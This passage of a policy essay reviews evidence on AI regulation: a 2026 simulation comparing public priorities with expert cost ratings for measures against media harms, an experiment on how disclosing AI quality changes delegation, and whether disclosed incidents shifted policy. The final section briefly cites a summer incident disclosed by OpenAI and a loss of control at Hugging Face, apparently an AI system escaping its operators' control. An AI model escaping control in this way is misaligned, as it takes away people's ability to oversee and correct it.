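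*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) compares the public's priorities with experts' views of cost for measures against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the measures and rated them for agreement, from 1 to 7, and priority, from 1 to 3. The researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a score out of 21. They then rated each measure's cost themselves, from 1 to 3, and marked a measure as unworkable if any of them considered it legally or technically impossible.

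The public and the panel both liked transparency but disagreed about coercion. A rule requiring news publishers to be open about their use of AI scored 19.74 with the public and had the lowest possible cost. The public's average agreement with legal action against news organisations that spread fake news was 5.8 out of 7, but the panel ruled it out because it would violate freedom of speech. In all, the panel ruled out 9 of the 31 measures against political manipulation.

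To estimate the benefits of a set of measures, a language model rewrote short stories about each harm as if the measures were in force, and a model rated how severe the harm was before and after. A search program then looked for the best sets of measures under different weights.

| Weight on harm reduction, cost, public priority | Average number of measures chosen | Fall in severity (on a 5-point scale) |
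|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1.28 |
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 1.58 |
| 50%, 50%, none | 3 | 1.67 |
| 50%, none, 50% | 7 | 1.73 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 2 | 1.19 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 2 | 1.42 |

Severity fell least when public priority had the most weight. This doesn't show that the public chooses badly, because the formula favours very short lists. It averages the public's scores but adds up the costs, so including a measure that is popular but not among the favourites lowers the total. When the researchers ignored cost and gave public priority half the weight, the program chose seven measures and severity fell nearly as much as with harm reduction alone, but the panel had ruled out some of those measures.

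The severity figures depend on a language model's ratings. These correlated fairly well with ratings from 109 people (0.79), but they are opinions about stories, not measurements of harm. The cost ratings came from the paper's own authors, who agreed with one another only moderately. The study is better evidence of where the public and experts disagree than of which rules would work.

### What people do when they learn more

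Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment in which people could delegate decisions to AI systems of unknown quality. They randomly assigned 330 participants to groups that differed in how many of the ten available systems were poor, meaning right only about 15% of the time. Depending on the group, participants saw no information about a system, its accuracy score, or both its accuracy score and the quality of its data.

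The table converts the payments that participants earned into extra correct answers, compared with a group that saw no information.

| Poor systems out of ten | Information shown | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy only | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy only | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy only | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 3.0 |

Accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people used AI. They helped people avoid poor systems, but a third of the poor systems also had high scores, which misled more people as poor systems became more common. Full information made people use AI more often when nine of the ten systems were poor.

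Because people were assigned to groups at random, the information must have caused these differences. This is good evidence that disclosure can change which products people accept, and that partial disclosure can fail when most products are bad. But it doesn't show what rules people would support. Someone might avoid an AI system after seeing its score and still think the government should allow it, or use it and still want tighter regulation.

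### Whether disclosed incidents led to stricter rules

The July incident is the closest thing to a natural test of whether disclosure changes what people will accept. Within weeks of OpenAI disclosing it, people demanded stricter rules, and some cited the incident as a reason. In a 2026 executive order, Newsom asked officials for a new definition of reportable incidents, which according to LawAI was to include losses of control like the one at Hugging Face. That connection would probably not have been made if officials hadn't learned what happened.

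The evidence that overall support changed is weaker. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, but ARI had already asked for binding standards in 2025. Schiff (2026) called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, where he also wrote that he had been hearing about the threat to humanity for years. Both probably held their positions already and used the incidents as new arguments for them.

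About a month after the incident, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. The company may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may have expected stricter rules and wanted to influence them. Meanwhile, the models were becoming more capable, which could have changed minds even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

The contrast between SB 1047 and SB 53 is even weaker evidence about disclosure. Companies objected to SB 1047 and mostly accepted SB 53, but SB 53 left out the audits, shutdown requirement and heavier penalties. Between the two bills, California also published its expert report, which favoured transparency backed by outside checks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. California's first annual summary of incidents will provide some of that evidence and a chance to see whether it changes legislators'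 votes.
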